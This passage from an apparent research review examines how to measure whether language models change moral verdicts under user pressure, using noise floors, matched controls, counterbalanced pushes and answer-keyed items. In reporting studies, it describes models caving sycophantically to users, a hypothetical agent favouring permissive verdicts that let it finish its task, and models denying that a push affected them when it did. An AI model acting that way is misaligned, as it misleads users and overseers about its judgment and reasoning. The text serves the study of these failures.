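| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% |
| All models | 8.3% | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% |

They conclude that flip rates under surface edits stay largely within a noise floor of 4 to 13%, while flip rates under a change in point of view clearly exceed it. The finding about point of view holds for all four models, but the one about surface edits is less certain because GPT-4.1's flip rate was nearly twice its own noise floor.

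The two rates also measure different things. The floor is the chance that three runs disagree at all, whereas the flip rate is how often a single new answer differs from the most common of the three. If a case has two possible verdicts and the rarer has probability $q$, three runs disagree with probability $3q(1-q)$. When $q$ is small, a single new run differs from the most common verdict with probability close to $q$, which is about a third of the chance that three runs disagree. Even when $q$ is one half, it is only two thirds of that chance. Measured the same way as the flips, the floor would therefore be around 3 to 5.5% for the four models together. The 7.5% for surface edits would exceed that, so trivial edits may well have had a small effect.

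Verdict changes can also favor one direction even when the flip rate is below the floor. DeepSeek V3 changed fewer verdicts after persuasion edits than its floor would suggest, but across the four models those edits clearly affected the direction of the changes. The following counts include only changes between blaming the narrator (alone or with others) and clearing him or her. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva repeatedly reran unedited texts, 15 changes went toward blame and 20 away from it, close to the even split expected from redraws. After edits meant to make the narrator look guilty, 1,931 went toward blame and 601 away from it.

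Edits meant to make the narrator look innocent also moved more verdicts toward blame (1,404) than away from it (938). One narrator asked whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. When the edit replaced his question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that models distrust people who defend themselves.

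That may be right, but noise could account for part of the backfire. Their reference was the most common of three verdicts, and most of these reference verdicts cleared the narrator, so random changes would mostly go toward blame. Noise could also have contributed to the imbalance across all the rewritten texts, where 5,426 changes went toward blame and 3,283 went away from it. Comparing the two kinds of persuasion is safer because both started from the same reference verdicts. About 76% of the crossings went toward blame after the incriminating edits, compared with 60% after the exculpating ones.

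### The shift toward exoneration

When van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed only the format of the request, the changes in verdict split 1,715 to 395 toward clearing the narrator. Their sample was balanced by first verdict, but most verdicts in the full collection clear the narrator. In such a sample, random variation alone would tend to move verdicts toward clearing the narrator, so some of the split may be an artefact.

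Balanced sampling explains little of the net shift toward exoneration. The sample was balanced only on GPT-4.1's first verdicts, so only GPT-4.1 could have had an excess of atypical first verdicts that would tend to revert. The other three models' first verdicts played no part in selecting the cases, so independent redraws of their verdicts would move equally in both directions. GPT-4.1 was also the steadiest of the four. Even if a fifth of its 600 narrator-blaming first verdicts were flukes, all three new formats reversed every one of them, and nothing moved the other way, this would explain only 360 of the net 1,320 moves toward exoneration.

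The sampling does affect the size of the ratio. Narrator-blaming verdicts were more common in this sample than in the full collection, so there were more of them to reverse. If verdicts had changed at the same rates in the full collection, the ratio would have been less lopsided.

The format that gave the models only the story matters more. It produced 775 moves toward exoneration and 100 toward blame, about half of the net shift. Replies in this format often gave advice, so a classifier model had to infer whom they blamed. Without this format, 940 moves toward exoneration and 295 toward blame remain. These came from two formats that still told the model to judge. One asked for the explanation before the verdict, and the other moved the instructions into the system prompt, the part of the input that developers normally use to set a model's task.

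This leaves a split of about three to one that neither the sampling nor a switch to advice-giving can explain. Rerunning the original format on the same 1,200 texts would show exactly how much to subtract for noise, since the published noise floor comes from the full collection, not the balanced sample. But that correction is unlikely to remove a gap this large. The format of the request evidently changes verdicts in a particular direction, though the counts cannot show whether the cause is sycophancy toward the narrator.

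Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute their results for the rewritten texts to base rates. This is a reasonable explanation of where changed verdicts end up, but it does not by itself explain a net movement, because a redraw returns each case to its own usual verdict, which may differ from the most common verdict in the collection.

### What a challenge adds

SycoLens, the replay method behind Huang and Zhang's results, makes the most thorough use of matched controls. Its roughly 760,000 replays cover eleven models and include arithmetic problems with known answers. For the moral part, each model first judged each of the 240 stories 21 times, which showed how settled its verdict on each one was. The answer replayed before the user's line usually matched the model's majority verdict.

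There were nine such lines. Four stated an opinion, three of them opposing the model's verdict with growing confidence and one supporting it. The other five disputed the answer without naming a verdict, and ranged from "Are you sure?" to insults. The control deleted the line and kept everything else, including the request for a final answer. The effect of line $\ell$ is

$$\Delta_{\ell} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\hat r_{i,\ell} - \hat r_{i,\text{control}}\right),$$

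where $\hat r_{i,\ell}$ is the share of replays of story $i$ in which the model's verdict ends up opposite to the replayed one, and $N$ is the number of stories.

The models that moved most when the user stated an opinion differed from those that moved most when the user merely disputed the answer. A fairly confident opinion shifted Claude Sonnet 5 by 25.5 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 2.9. "I don't think your answer is right" shifted Sonnet 5 by 4.0 points and Sonnet 4.6 by 15.2. Huang and Zhang compared the rankings using rank correlation, which is 1 when two lines put the models in the same order and near 0 when the orders are unrelated. The rankings correlated at 0.82 among the three opposing opinions and 0.88 among the three civil disputes, but at −0.01 on average between an opinion and a dispute. Huang and Zhang also found this separation when they reworded every line and used 80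 new stories. It shrank when the models had to answer yes or no, partly because pressure made them say "no" more often.

A control can easily differ from the challenge in more than one respect, as Gupta and colleagues show in their audit of SycEval. This benchmark reports more caving when an objection comes before the model's answer than when it comes after. In its milder objections, only the early version named an alternative answer. When Gupta and colleagues named one in both versions, the models caved less to the early objection than to the late one in three of the five set-ups tested. In another test, they slightly reworded the instruction about answer format and moved it from the objection to the question. On the same 36 questions, this raised caving by 19.0 points in Qwen2.5-3B and lowered it by 7.8 in Qwen3-4B.

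They also drew 20 replies for each question in each condition. A model that caves in one reply out of five will usually keep its answer in its most likely reply, so a test that collects only that reply would record no caving. The control and the challenge should also run at about the same time, because companies can change how they serve a model. When Huang and Zhang repeated identical requests to Gemini 3.5 Flash, its flip rate in response to a fairly confident opinion had fallen by 29 points, and they collected those replies again.

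### Cases near the boundary

The noise floor is highest where a model's own runs are split, and challenges also have their largest effects there. Huang and Zhang compared stories on which all 21 first verdicts agreed with stories on which at least four differed from the rest. The effect of a fairly confident opposing opinion was 39.7 points larger on the divided stories, and the effect of replying "I don't think your answer is right" was 36.5 points larger. On the ten stories where Claude Sonnet 5's first verdicts were divided, the opposing opinion shifted its verdicts by 91.7 points.

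A model can still change its verdict when challenged on a case where its noise floor is zero, meaning that its first verdicts all agreed. The same opinion shifted Sonnet 5 by 17.5 points on the stories where its 21 verdicts had been unanimous. For the three models that opinions moved most, such stories accounted for about half of the total effect because there were so many of them.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) explain why flip rates depend so much on the starting point. They tested thirteen versions of open models with seven or eight billion parameters on factual multiple-choice questions. For each question they measured the model's lead, which is the log odds of its own answer over the suggested one, and the push, which is the amount a user's suggestion reduced that lead by. The answer flips to the suggestion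 only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

The push varied by at most a factor of two or three between loosely and firmly held answers, while the lead grew several-fold. Training after pretraining made leads much larger. The resulting models often flipped less than their predecessors, even though the same suggestion pushed them just as far. Yao and colleagues therefore compare models only on answers they hold equally firmly. Comparing the two directions of moral revision requires the same precaution. If a model's "impermissible" verdicts have smaller leads than its "permissible" ones, an equally strong push will overturn more of them.

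In conversation, models sometimes gave up an answer even when it had a large lead. When the user replied with "I think the answer is" and a wrong option, the post-trained OLMo-2 models gave up all of their firmest answers. Yao and colleagues call this compliance rather than updating on evidence, because the models responded the same way however firmly they had held an answer.

### How far a first answer holds

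Huang and Zhang also tested what happens when the replayed answer is one the model seldom gives. They used 321 model-story pairs in which the model had given its minority verdict at least once. An independent redraw would have given the majority verdict 79% of the time. Leaving the minority answer in the conversation, without challenging it, cut that rate by more than half, to about 33%.

Models can return to their usual verdict even when the user agrees with the unusual one. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna gave up about 39% of their minority answers after the user wrote a line supporting those answers. A raw count would include these changes as revisions under user pressure, even though the user had supported the answers the models gave up.

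Subtracting the control has its own drawback, because the result then depends on how stable the answer is when nobody challenges it. Huang and Zhang replaced the models' natural minority answers with a bare verdict without reasoning. The models reversed both kinds of answer at the same rate under the opposing opinion, but the opinion's measured effect was 9.0 points smaller for the bare verdict, entirely because the bare verdict had flipped more often in the control. The difference measures how much the challenge added to the reversal rate. Someone who wants to know how often a challenged verdict survives also needs the unsubtracted rate.

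The correction hardly matters for some recent models. GPT-6 Astra reversed its ordinary first verdicts in 2 of 24,000 replays and never in the control, so there was almost no variation to subtract.

### The objection from standing bias

Suppose a model calls doubtful shortcuts permissible in 80% of runs because permission lets it finish its task. When it says "impermissible", a rerun will probably produce "permissible", and a matched control will tend to do the same. Subtracting the control then removes the bias a critic wanted to find. The baseline also allows a noisy model more changes of verdict than a steady one, even though, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue, arbitrary changes of verdict are a fault in themselves.

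The objection is right about what the subtraction leaves out, but the bias in this example is in the first verdicts, which researchers can test directly by comparing twin cases that differ only in the incentive, as Reblitz-Richardson did with the hospital administrator. If the model says "permissible" in 80% of runs when permission serves its task and in 50% when it doesn't, the incentive has shifted its verdicts by 30 percentage points before any revision. A model that rationalizes in its first answer may have no reason to revise later, so a null result against the matched control is evidence only about the challenge's effect.

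A subtler version of the objection is that the control may itself let the model slide toward the convenient verdict, because it still asks the model to state its answer again. Subtracting the control would hide this too, but comparing it with the redraw baseline can expose it. If inconvenient first answers change in the control at nearly the full redraw rate while convenient ones stay the same, the model keeps convenient answers more often than its ordinary variation can explain.

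### The invented table after a control replay

Suppose the researcher drew the 200 invented dilemmas from a larger pool in which the agent called 70% of the acts permissible, then compared the revisions after "are you sure?" with reruns in new conversations and with control replays.

| Verdicts that changed (invented data) | First verdict "impermissible" (of 100) | First verdict "permissible" (of 100) |
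|---|---|---|
| New conversation, first answer absent | 42 | 18 |
| Control replay, first answer kept | 28 | 12 |
| After "are you sure?" | 40 | 20 |

Keeping the first answer in the conversation makes the agent steadier, and the matched control allows for this. Only 40 verdicts changed in the control replay, compared with 60 after the question, so the question reversed 20 more, 12 of them toward "permissible" and 8 toward "impermissible". The noise floor doesn't allow for the added steadiness, so by that measure the question had no effect, because 60 verdicts also changed in the new conversations. The redraw baseline doesn't allow for it either, and predicts a larger gap between the two groups (24 points) than the question produced (20).

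Of the original 20-point gap, 16 points were already present in the control, which leaves 4 that the question might explain. If the control and challenged replays were independent samples, the standard error of this 4-point difference would be about 8.4 points. Using the same dilemmas in both could lower the standard error, but not below 4.2, so the difference could be due to chance in either case. With independent samples, reducing the 95% margin of error to 4 points would require roughly 1,700 dilemmas of each kind.

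Even the direction of the remaining difference depends on the scale. The question multiplied the odds of a reversal by 1.71 for "impermissible" verdicts and by 1.83 for "permissible" ones, so on the odds scale it weakened "permissible", the convenient verdict, slightly more.

The control's own 16-point gap looks like a return to the agent's usual answers. Keeping the first answer in the conversation cut reversals by a third in both groups, from 42 to 28 and from 18 to 12, so the agent was no more likely to keep convenient answers than inconvenient ones. On this view, "are you sure?" makes the agent's answers less consistent, but there is no good evidence that it pushes the agent toward permission. A separate question is whether the agent calls 70% of the acts permissible because permission is convenient. Answering it would require twin dilemmas in which the agent has no task to finish.

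## The view that opposite challenges should move a model equally

A matched control shows how much a challenge changed a model's verdicts, but not whether the opposite challenge would have changed them as much. Counterbalanced challenges test this with matched pairs that differ only in the verdict they favour. On this view, an unbiased model changes its verdicts as much in response to one challenge as to the other.

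Bayes' rule gives a reason to expect this. The log odds of a claim are the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability that it is false. In these terms the rule reads

$$\log\frac{P(H \mid e)}{P(\text{not } H \mid e)} = \log\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} + \log\frac{P(e \mid H)}{P(e \mid \text{not } H)}.$$

The last term is the strength of the evidence, which does not depend on the agent's prior belief in $H$. Two equally strong arguments for opposite verdicts should therefore shift an agent's log odds equally far, even if the agent started out badly calibrated. Like the martingale tests, this comparison can be made without an answer key, but it requires two equally strong arguments, which are hard to find on moral questions.

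### Three versions of each case

Blandfort and colleagues run every case in three versions: with no push, with a push toward option A, and with a matched push toward option B. In their main task, a model chooses which of two groups to save from death, such as four poor people or six rich ones. The groups differ in gender, age, wealth, handedness or nationality, and contain one to ten people. Each group appears equally often at each size and in each position, so a tendency to pick the larger group or the first option won't be mistaken for a preference between rich and poor.

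The push is in the same prompt as the question, so these are not strictly verdict revisions. The same three versions would work for revisions if the push came after a first verdict.

Let $r_c(d)$ be the odds of choosing option $d$ in version $c$, where $c = 0$ means no push. Steerability toward $d$ is the change in log odds that a push toward $d$ produces, and asymmetry is the difference between the two steerabilities:

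$$s(d) = \log r_d(d) - \log r_0(d), \qquad \text{Asym}(A,B) = s(B) - s(A).$$

In their worked example, a model saves the young in 60% of unpushed runs and the old in 40%. A push toward the young raises their share to 80%, and a push toward the old raises the old's share to 45%. Then

$$s(\text{young}) = \ln\frac{0.80}{0.20} - \ln\frac{0.60}{0.40} \approx 0.98,$$

$$s(\text{old}) = \ln\frac{0.45}{0.55} - \ln\frac{0.40}{0.60} \approx 0.20.$$

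The asymmetry is 0.20 − 0.98 = −0.78, so the model is much easier to push toward the young. Log odds are better than percentage points here because percentages have less room to move near the ends of the scale. A push that multiplies the odds by 1.5 raises a 50% share to 60%, but a 90% share only to 93%.

Asymmetry is easier to interpret if both movements are on one axis. Let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be the changes in the log odds of B when the user pushes toward A and toward B, respectively. Then $s(B) = x_B$ and $s(A) = -x_A$, so the asymmetry equals $x_A + x_B$. Equally effective pushes cancel, leaving any movement toward B that does not depend on which way the user pushed.

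That remainder can be large. In a small pilot, GPT-5.2 (with reasoning off) decided whether to first treat mass-casualty patients arriving by private ambulance from a residential community or those arriving on foot from a bus terminal. Without a push, it chose the patients on foot 47% of the time. It chose them 81% of the time when the prompt said that the chief of emergency medicine preferred them, and 88% of the time when the prompt said that the chief preferred the ambulance patients. A researcher who tested only the first push would have concluded that the model follows the chief's preference.

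The unpushed runs are worth repeating extra times, because the formula uses their result twice. If the model happens to choose B less often in these runs than it usually would, the push toward B will seem more effective than it is and the push toward A less effective, and the two errors add up.

### Shifts, asymmetries and backfires

Blandfort and colleagues tested DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.2, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B, each with and without reasoning. They used seven kinds of push, including the user's preference, a survey result, an appeal to what a helpful assistant would do, and three worked examples in which one group always won. They also adapted BBQ, an existing benchmark for social stereotypes, and DailyDilemmas, an existing benchmark that sets everyday values against each other. A condition in the table is one combination of model, topic and kind of push. It counts as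 neutral if the model's choices without a push did not differ detectably from an even split.

| Benchmark | Average shift from a push | Change on a plain rerun | Neutral conditions with asymmetry | The same, corrected for multiple tests | Significant effects opposite to the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving lives | 15.0 points | 1.1 points | 44.4% | 43.0% | 17.7% |
| BBQ | 17.7 points | 1.7 points | 39.3% | 28.6% | 10.5% |
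| DailyDilemmas | 12.3 points | 2.5 points | 8.8% | 3.4% | 0.2% |

The shifts are 5 to 14 times as large as the rerun noise, so chance does not explain them. Chance alone would make about 5% of the asymmetry tests significant before correction. The first two benchmarks are far above that rate, but DailyDilemmas is not. The case for widespread asymmetry is therefore weakest on the benchmark closest to the moral questions that people bring to chatbots. But the pushes in DailyDilemmas named an abstract value that the options did not mention, which may have weakened their effect. Also, 18.5% of all DailyDilemmas conditions, including those that were not neutral, were asymmetric.

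A model's preference before it is challenged doesn't reliably predict which direction it is easier to push. In the life-saving task, models were easier to push further toward the option they already preferred, but on the other two benchmarks they were easier to push away from it, so no single correction based on their first verdicts would work for all three.

Backfires, or effects opposite to the push, came mainly from certain models. When the models answered without reasoning, about three quarters of GPT-5.2's significant effects on the first two benchmarks were backfires, while DeepSeek almost never backfired. When models wrote out their reasoning, backfires often came with remarks about fairness or discrimination, as if the push had drawn attention to a bias that the model then overcorrected.

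In a follow-up question, Blandfort and colleagues asked models whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence them and whether it had worked. In 78% of trials from conditions with a significant backfire, the model identified the push but denied that it had made any difference. Some of these denials could be correct. If a push raises the share of some choice from 50% to 70%, five out of seven of those choices would have happened anyway, and denying an effect in those cases is accurate. But the models denied an effect far too consistently for their answers to help detect one.

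### What else has to match

Two pushes for opposite verdicts can still differ in other ways. Both should name a verdict or neither should, since Gupta and colleagues found that naming an answer makes models cave more often. The pushes also differ if the question is always "Is this permissible?", because a user who argues for permission is then also arguing for the word "yes".

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, measured such effects in ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, using 20 moral dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. The basic step compares two forms of one question. Let $p_+$ be how often a model endorses some course of action when "yes" endorses it ("Do you approve?"), and $p_-$ how often it does so when "no" endorses it ("Do you oppose?"). Then

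$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-.$$

The first quantity estimates the model's moral stance, and the second estimates the pull of the answer form. If a model endorses the action in 80% of runs when "yes" means endorsement and in 60% of runs when "no" does, it has a stance of 0.4 in favour and a pull of 0.2 toward "yes".

A pull toward "yes" could come from the word itself, from its position as the first option, or from a tendency to affirm whatever the question proposes. Huang separated these by also reversing the order of the options and by replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without extended thinking, had a pull of −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1. Of this, −0.70 came from the word "no" and −0.21 from position, with almost no tendency to affirm or reject the proposal itself. GPT-5.6 Luna had a pull of only −0.08 when the options were "yes"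 and "no", but with neutral labels it had a pull of +0.42 toward the affirmative verdict. An ordinary yes/no test can therefore miss a pull toward affirming if a pull toward the word "no" offsets it.

A fixed pull toward "yes" or "no" has little effect on a study of revisions, because it is also present in the control and mostly disappears in the subtraction. A pull that changes under pressure can distort the results. Huang and Zhang asked models about the same stories in two ways, "was the action wrong?" and "was the action acceptable?", and added the two rates of "yes". A consistent model says "yes" to exactly one of the two questions, so its rates add up to 100%. Without pressure, the models' totals were within 6.6 percentage points of that. Under pressure, the total fell detectably in 37 of 90 combinations of model and user line, and rose detectably in 9. The largest change was a fall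 of 26.4 points, in Claude Sonnet 4.6. A study that asked only whether the action was wrong would have recorded half of that, about 13 points, as a shift toward leniency.

Asking both questions removes this error if the pull affects both equally and neither answer is at 0% or 100%. Avoiding fixed answers is a more general remedy. Huang let models state their decisions in their own words and had other models transcribe them. Transcribers from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored.

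Opposite challenges should also be equally far from the model's first verdict. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) had eight models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.7-Max, judge 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale between two options. They then presented each dilemma again, reminded the model of its earlier answer, and argued for a specific position one to six steps away, on the other side of the scale.

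Models readily adopted nearby positions but seldom distant ones. A recommended position four or more steps away gained almost no probability in any model, and none in 157 trials of Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the models became less sure of their original answer. Adoption fell off at an estimated 2.3 to 3.6 steps for most older or smaller models and 4.0 to 4.6 steps for newer ones, although only five of the eight estimates were precise. DeepSeek-V3.2 was an exception because its adoption peaked at four steps. The pattern did not hold for 17 factual questions.

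On average, models closed 30 to 50% of the gap when it was one or two steps wide, and 7 to 24% when it was four or more. Wang and Koch interpret this as resistance that grows with the gap. But closing 40% of a two-step gap and 16% of a five-step gap are both moves of 0.8 steps, so distant arguments may move a model's average answer about as far as near ones. There is stronger evidence that models rarely adopt the distant position.

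Pushing a model toward the two ends of the scale is a balanced test only if its first answer is in the middle. If it first answers 3 on a scale from 1 to 7, one end is two steps away and the other is four. Pushing it toward 1 and 5 would be fairer, because both are two steps away. For verdicts with only two values, the equivalent is to compare verdicts the model holds equally firmly, as Yao and colleagues did with factual answers.

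### Equal wording and unequal evidence

Even when all of these conditions are met, two sentences of the same form can deserve different weight. If a case already mentions a signed consent form, "the owner objected to it" is less credible than "the owner agreed to it". And if an act is wrong, the best argument against it will usually be stronger than the best argument for it. A sound judge would respond unequally to such pairs, and the test would classify that judge as biased. Atwell and colleagues raise the same difficulty for sycophancy tests in general.

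Blandfort and colleagues found that, on BBQ questions about income, models linked negative traits to the poorer person 68% of the time, and that pushes against this stereotype worked much better than pushes toward it. Most people would prefer this asymmetry to an equal response. The researchers therefore treat asymmetry as something to explain, not as a fault in itself.

One reply is to use pushes that contain no evidence. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, add a sentence to the prompt that expresses an opinion and gives no reason for it, such as certainty that the narrator of a Reddit story was in the wrong, or certainty that the narrator was not. Their score compares how often a model gives a chosen reference verdict under the two nudges. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is

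$$S = \log_{10}\frac{P(\text{reference verdict} \mid \text{nudge toward it})}{P(\text{reference verdict} \mid \text{nudge away from it})}.$$

All six models had positive scores on 500 Reddit stories, with "the narrator was wrong" as the reference verdict. Mistral Large 3 averaged 0.52, which corresponds to giving that verdict more than three times as often when nudged toward it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.13, which corresponds to giving it about a third more often. The two prompts contain the same facts, so only the user's stance can account for the difference.

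SWAY does not measure asymmetry, however, because it has no version without a nudge. A model that goes from 50% to 70% under one nudge and to 30% under the other gets the same score as a model that starts at 70%, stays there under the first nudge, and falls to 30% under the second. The score also depends on which verdict is used as the reference. If nudges move "wrong" between 10% and 20%, $S$ is 0.30 with "wrong" as the reference but 0.05 with "not wrong", although the verdicts are the same. Adding a version without a nudge would fix the first problem, and using log odds would fix the second.

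Even a bare opinion can be evidence, but two opposite opinions from the same stranger should be about equally strong evidence. The comparison requires only this, but the assumption fails when the speaker has a stake in the verdict. A narrator who admits fault is more believable than one who denies it, which might partly explain why self-justification backfired in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's Reddit dilemmas. The nudges in SWAY largely avoid this problem by referring to the narrator in the third person.

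A model could pass such a test by ignoring everything users say. Bhalla and Gligorić brought most scores on a set of debate questions close to zero with a prompt that makes a model work out what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. They then checked for this problem and found that, with the same prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still changed its answers when the user supplied evidence for or against a claim.

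Evidence-free pushes don't show how a model treats arguments, which is what many people most want to know. To study this, a researcher can rate the arguments and control for differences in their strength. Wang and Koch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate all 546 of their arguments for persuasiveness, clarity and fit with the recommended position, without telling it how far that position was from the tested model's first answer. Controlling for these ratings, along with length and emotional tone, changed the estimated effect of distance by only 3 to 19%, and the effect kept its direction in all eight models.

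The same method could also compare arguments for "permissible" with arguments for "impermissible". But if the rater shares the tested model's leaning toward permission, it will overrate the permissive arguments, and the adjustment will remove part of the bias it is supposed to expose. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was itself one of the eight tested models. Human raters with different moral views would be a better check, although persuasiveness is not the same as evidential strength.

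The kind of push a study uses can determine whether reasoning appears to make models more or less pliable. In the life-saving task, switching reasoning on reduced the effect of social pushes, such as the user's preference or feelings, by 65% on average, but more than tripled the effect of the three worked examples. In their written reasoning, the models often treated the examples as clues to a hidden rule of the task.

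### Reversing who benefits

The third reply is to keep the case and the arguments fixed and reverse which verdict the user wants. Suppose a user has bet a friend that the model will call an act permissible, and in a second version has bet that the model will call it impermissible. The bet has no bearing on whether the act is right, so it should affect neither the verdict nor the model's response to an argument about it. If the arguments for permissibility are stronger, they are equally so in both versions, so that imbalance can't explain a difference between the model's responses.

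Let $L_1$ be the asymmetry toward "permissible" when that verdict is convenient, and $L_2$ the asymmetry toward "permissible" when "impermissible" is convenient. If convenience simply adds to whatever else moves the model, its effect is

$$\frac{L_1 - L_2}{2}.$$

If $L_1 = 0.6$ and $L_2 = 0.4$, for example, convenience contributes 0.1. The remaining 0.5 is a lean toward permission that appears whoever benefits, and it could come from better arguments or from general leniency. Reblitz-Richardson's twin scenario for the hospital administrator removed the incentive instead of reversing it. With a reversal, both versions mention a stake, so the mere mention of money or jobs can't explain the result.

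The swap is harder when the interest is an agent's own task, because finishing a task usually does someone some good, and that can be a real reason to permit a shortcut. To keep the moral facts fixed, the researcher has to attach the benefit to the verdict itself or make sure the same amount of good is at stake whichever verdict the agent gives.

Few experiments have used this design on moral verdicts, and no published study appears to have reversed which verdict benefits a model and then asked it to reconsider. The closest work on users' interests describes each conflict twice, once from each party's side. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses 1,591 such pairs of accounts and counts how often a model tells both parties they were not at fault. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) calls this the clearest sign of excessive accommodation, because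 favouring both sides requires inconsistent judgments.

A model that hears both parties' accounts of a dispute and clears the narrator each time has made a mistake only if somebody was at fault, since two people can fall out without either having done wrong. Where exactly one party was to blame, these double acquittals should be compared with double convictions. A model that errs at random, and equally often about the guilty and the innocent, will produce equal numbers of both. An excess of double acquittals shows a lean toward clearing people, which may be favouritism toward the narrator or leniency toward everyone. A bystander's account of the same dispute would help to tell these apart.

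The closest experiments on a model's own interest change which model it believes it is. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, had GPT-4o match positive and negative words with "GPT" or "Gemini". When it was unaware of its identity, it favoured GPT in 53% of the matches. When told that it was ChatGPT, it did so in 94%, and when told that it was Gemini, in fewer than 1%. Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured its own name in 99% of matches when told its true identity, but this dropped only to 56% when it was told that it was ChatGPT. Lehr and colleagues also found self-preference when models assessed job candidates and AI products. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports a partial version of this swap, in which models judge an action safer and more correct if they believe they took it themselves.

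These studies show that reversing an interest can reverse a judgment, so the design is practical. But they record separate first judgments, and it is still an open question whether an interest also changes how a model responds to a challenge.

### Consistent answers and accepted framings

Counterbalancing cancels whatever the two versions share, including the user's account of the facts. If both versions describe a rule as a formality, a model may respond equally to both arguments and still get the case wrong because it accepted that description.

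De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) show in *Consistency Is Not Validity* that a model's consistency can be a poor guide to the quality of its judgment. They trained a small Gemma-4 model to argue about moral dilemmas from classic novels, rewarding it according to its own comparisons of which arguments were better. When they tested it on other material, the share of its verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas that changed when the two options switched places fell from 14.3% to 6.6%, an improvement on the usual consistency check.

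Other measures did not improve. The share of everyday conflicts in which the model sided with the narrator from both perspectives barely changed, from 45.3% before training to 44.0% after. The share of replies that accepted the user's framing rose from 5.2% to 7.5%. On fables with a known moral, accuracy fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

With four chosen examples in its prompt, the untrained model showed an even sharper contrast. Only 2.1% of its verdicts depended on the order of the options, but it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts. It also called 32 of 587 clear-cut scenarios irresolvable, up from 5. However, the examples reduced double siding to 26.8%.

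De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained one small model, once per set-up, and used the tested model itself to score the framing measure, though a check with a larger Gemma model confirmed that acceptance rose after training. Their consistency check tested the order of the options, not opposite arguments. An equal response to opposite arguments is evidence against a lean toward one verdict but, like consistency across option orders, it is little evidence that the verdicts are good. For example, a model that gives in to every argument has an asymmetry of zero if it gives in equally on both sides.

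### Matched arguments in the invented data

Suppose the researcher in the invented example writes two arguments for each dilemma, one for each verdict, and adjusts them until human raters find them equally strong. She then replays each case and shows the agent the argument against its first verdict.

| Verdicts that changed (invented data) | First verdict "impermissible" (of 100) | First verdict "permissible" (of 100) |
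|---|---|---|
| Control replay, no argument | 28 | 12 |
| Argument for the opposite verdict | 50 | 45 |
| Added by the argument | 22 | 33 |

The raw counts lean slightly toward permission, with 50 moves toward it and 45 away. Subtracting the control reverses the lean, leaving 22 moves toward "permissible" and 33 toward "impermissible". The agent therefore seems more responsive to arguments against its own convenience.

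The reversal is within the margin of error. If the four sets of replays are independent samples, the difference of 11 points has a standard error of about 9 points, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 29 points toward "impermissible" to 7 toward "permissible". The arguments multiplied the odds of a change toward "permissible" by 2.6 and toward "impermissible" by 6.0, so steerability on the log-odds scale is 0.94 and 1.79 respectively. The asymmetry of −0.85 has a standard error of 0.47, so its 95% interval also just includes zero. Bringing the margin of error on the percentage scale below 11 points would take about 260 dilemmas of each kind.

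This version of the test has a flaw that adding more dilemmas would not fix. The two columns contain different cases, and each case received only one of its two arguments. There may be more reasons against the acts the agent first called permissible than it had noticed. Giving both arguments for every dilemma would allow a comparison within each case. Repeating the test with the convenient verdict reversed would show whether convenience contributes to the difference.

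## The view that revisions should be judged where the answer is known

A model that gives in equally to opposite arguments passes a symmetry test, even if it gives up right verdicts as readily as wrong ones. To catch this, researchers need anchored items, which are cases where ground truth or a strong consensus among experts or the public has settled the answer in advance. On these items, a change of verdict is either a correction or a capitulation (giving up a right answer), and researchers can count the two separately.

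The two counts show whether drift toward "permissible" comes from an over-cautious model correcting its first verdicts. They may also help in judging contested cases, since drift on questions without agreed answers is less worrying in a model whose revisions are mostly corrections when the answer is known.

### Nine models and 972,000 responses

In June 2026, Kim and Flanigan applied this standard to nine models of the GPT-4o and Llama 3 generation. They used 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 moral ones. The moral questions came from ETHICS, a collection of short scenarios labelled with a consensus verdict. Every question had two options, and each option was the labelled answer half the time. In the test prompts, a note above the question said that either experts or most respondents had chosen a certain option, without giving a reason. The note came in three strengths and favoured either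 the labelled answer or the other option. Combined with three styles of prompt, these variations produced 36 versions of each question.

The harmful compliance rate is the share of initially right answers that a model abandons when the note favours the wrong one. The beneficial compliance rate is the share of initially wrong answers that it corrects when the note favours the right one. Kim and Flanigan divide the beneficial rate by the harmful rate, so a ratio above 1 means a model follows good advice more readily than bad. The model did not see its first answer again, so the rates compare separate answers and do not measure revisions within a conversation. The table gives the results for the strongest notes.

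| Model | Factual accuracy | Factual ratio | Moral accuracy | Moral harmful rate | Moral beneficial rate | Moral ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7% | 3.26 | 48.6% | 13.1% | 15.3% | 1.17 |
| GPT-4o mini | 76.3% | 1.43 | 47.9% | 68.2% | 62.4% | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77.6% | 2.43 | 49.4% | 10.4% | 12.4% | 1.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.2% | 1.32 | 50.3% | 38.2% | 36.5% | 0.96 |
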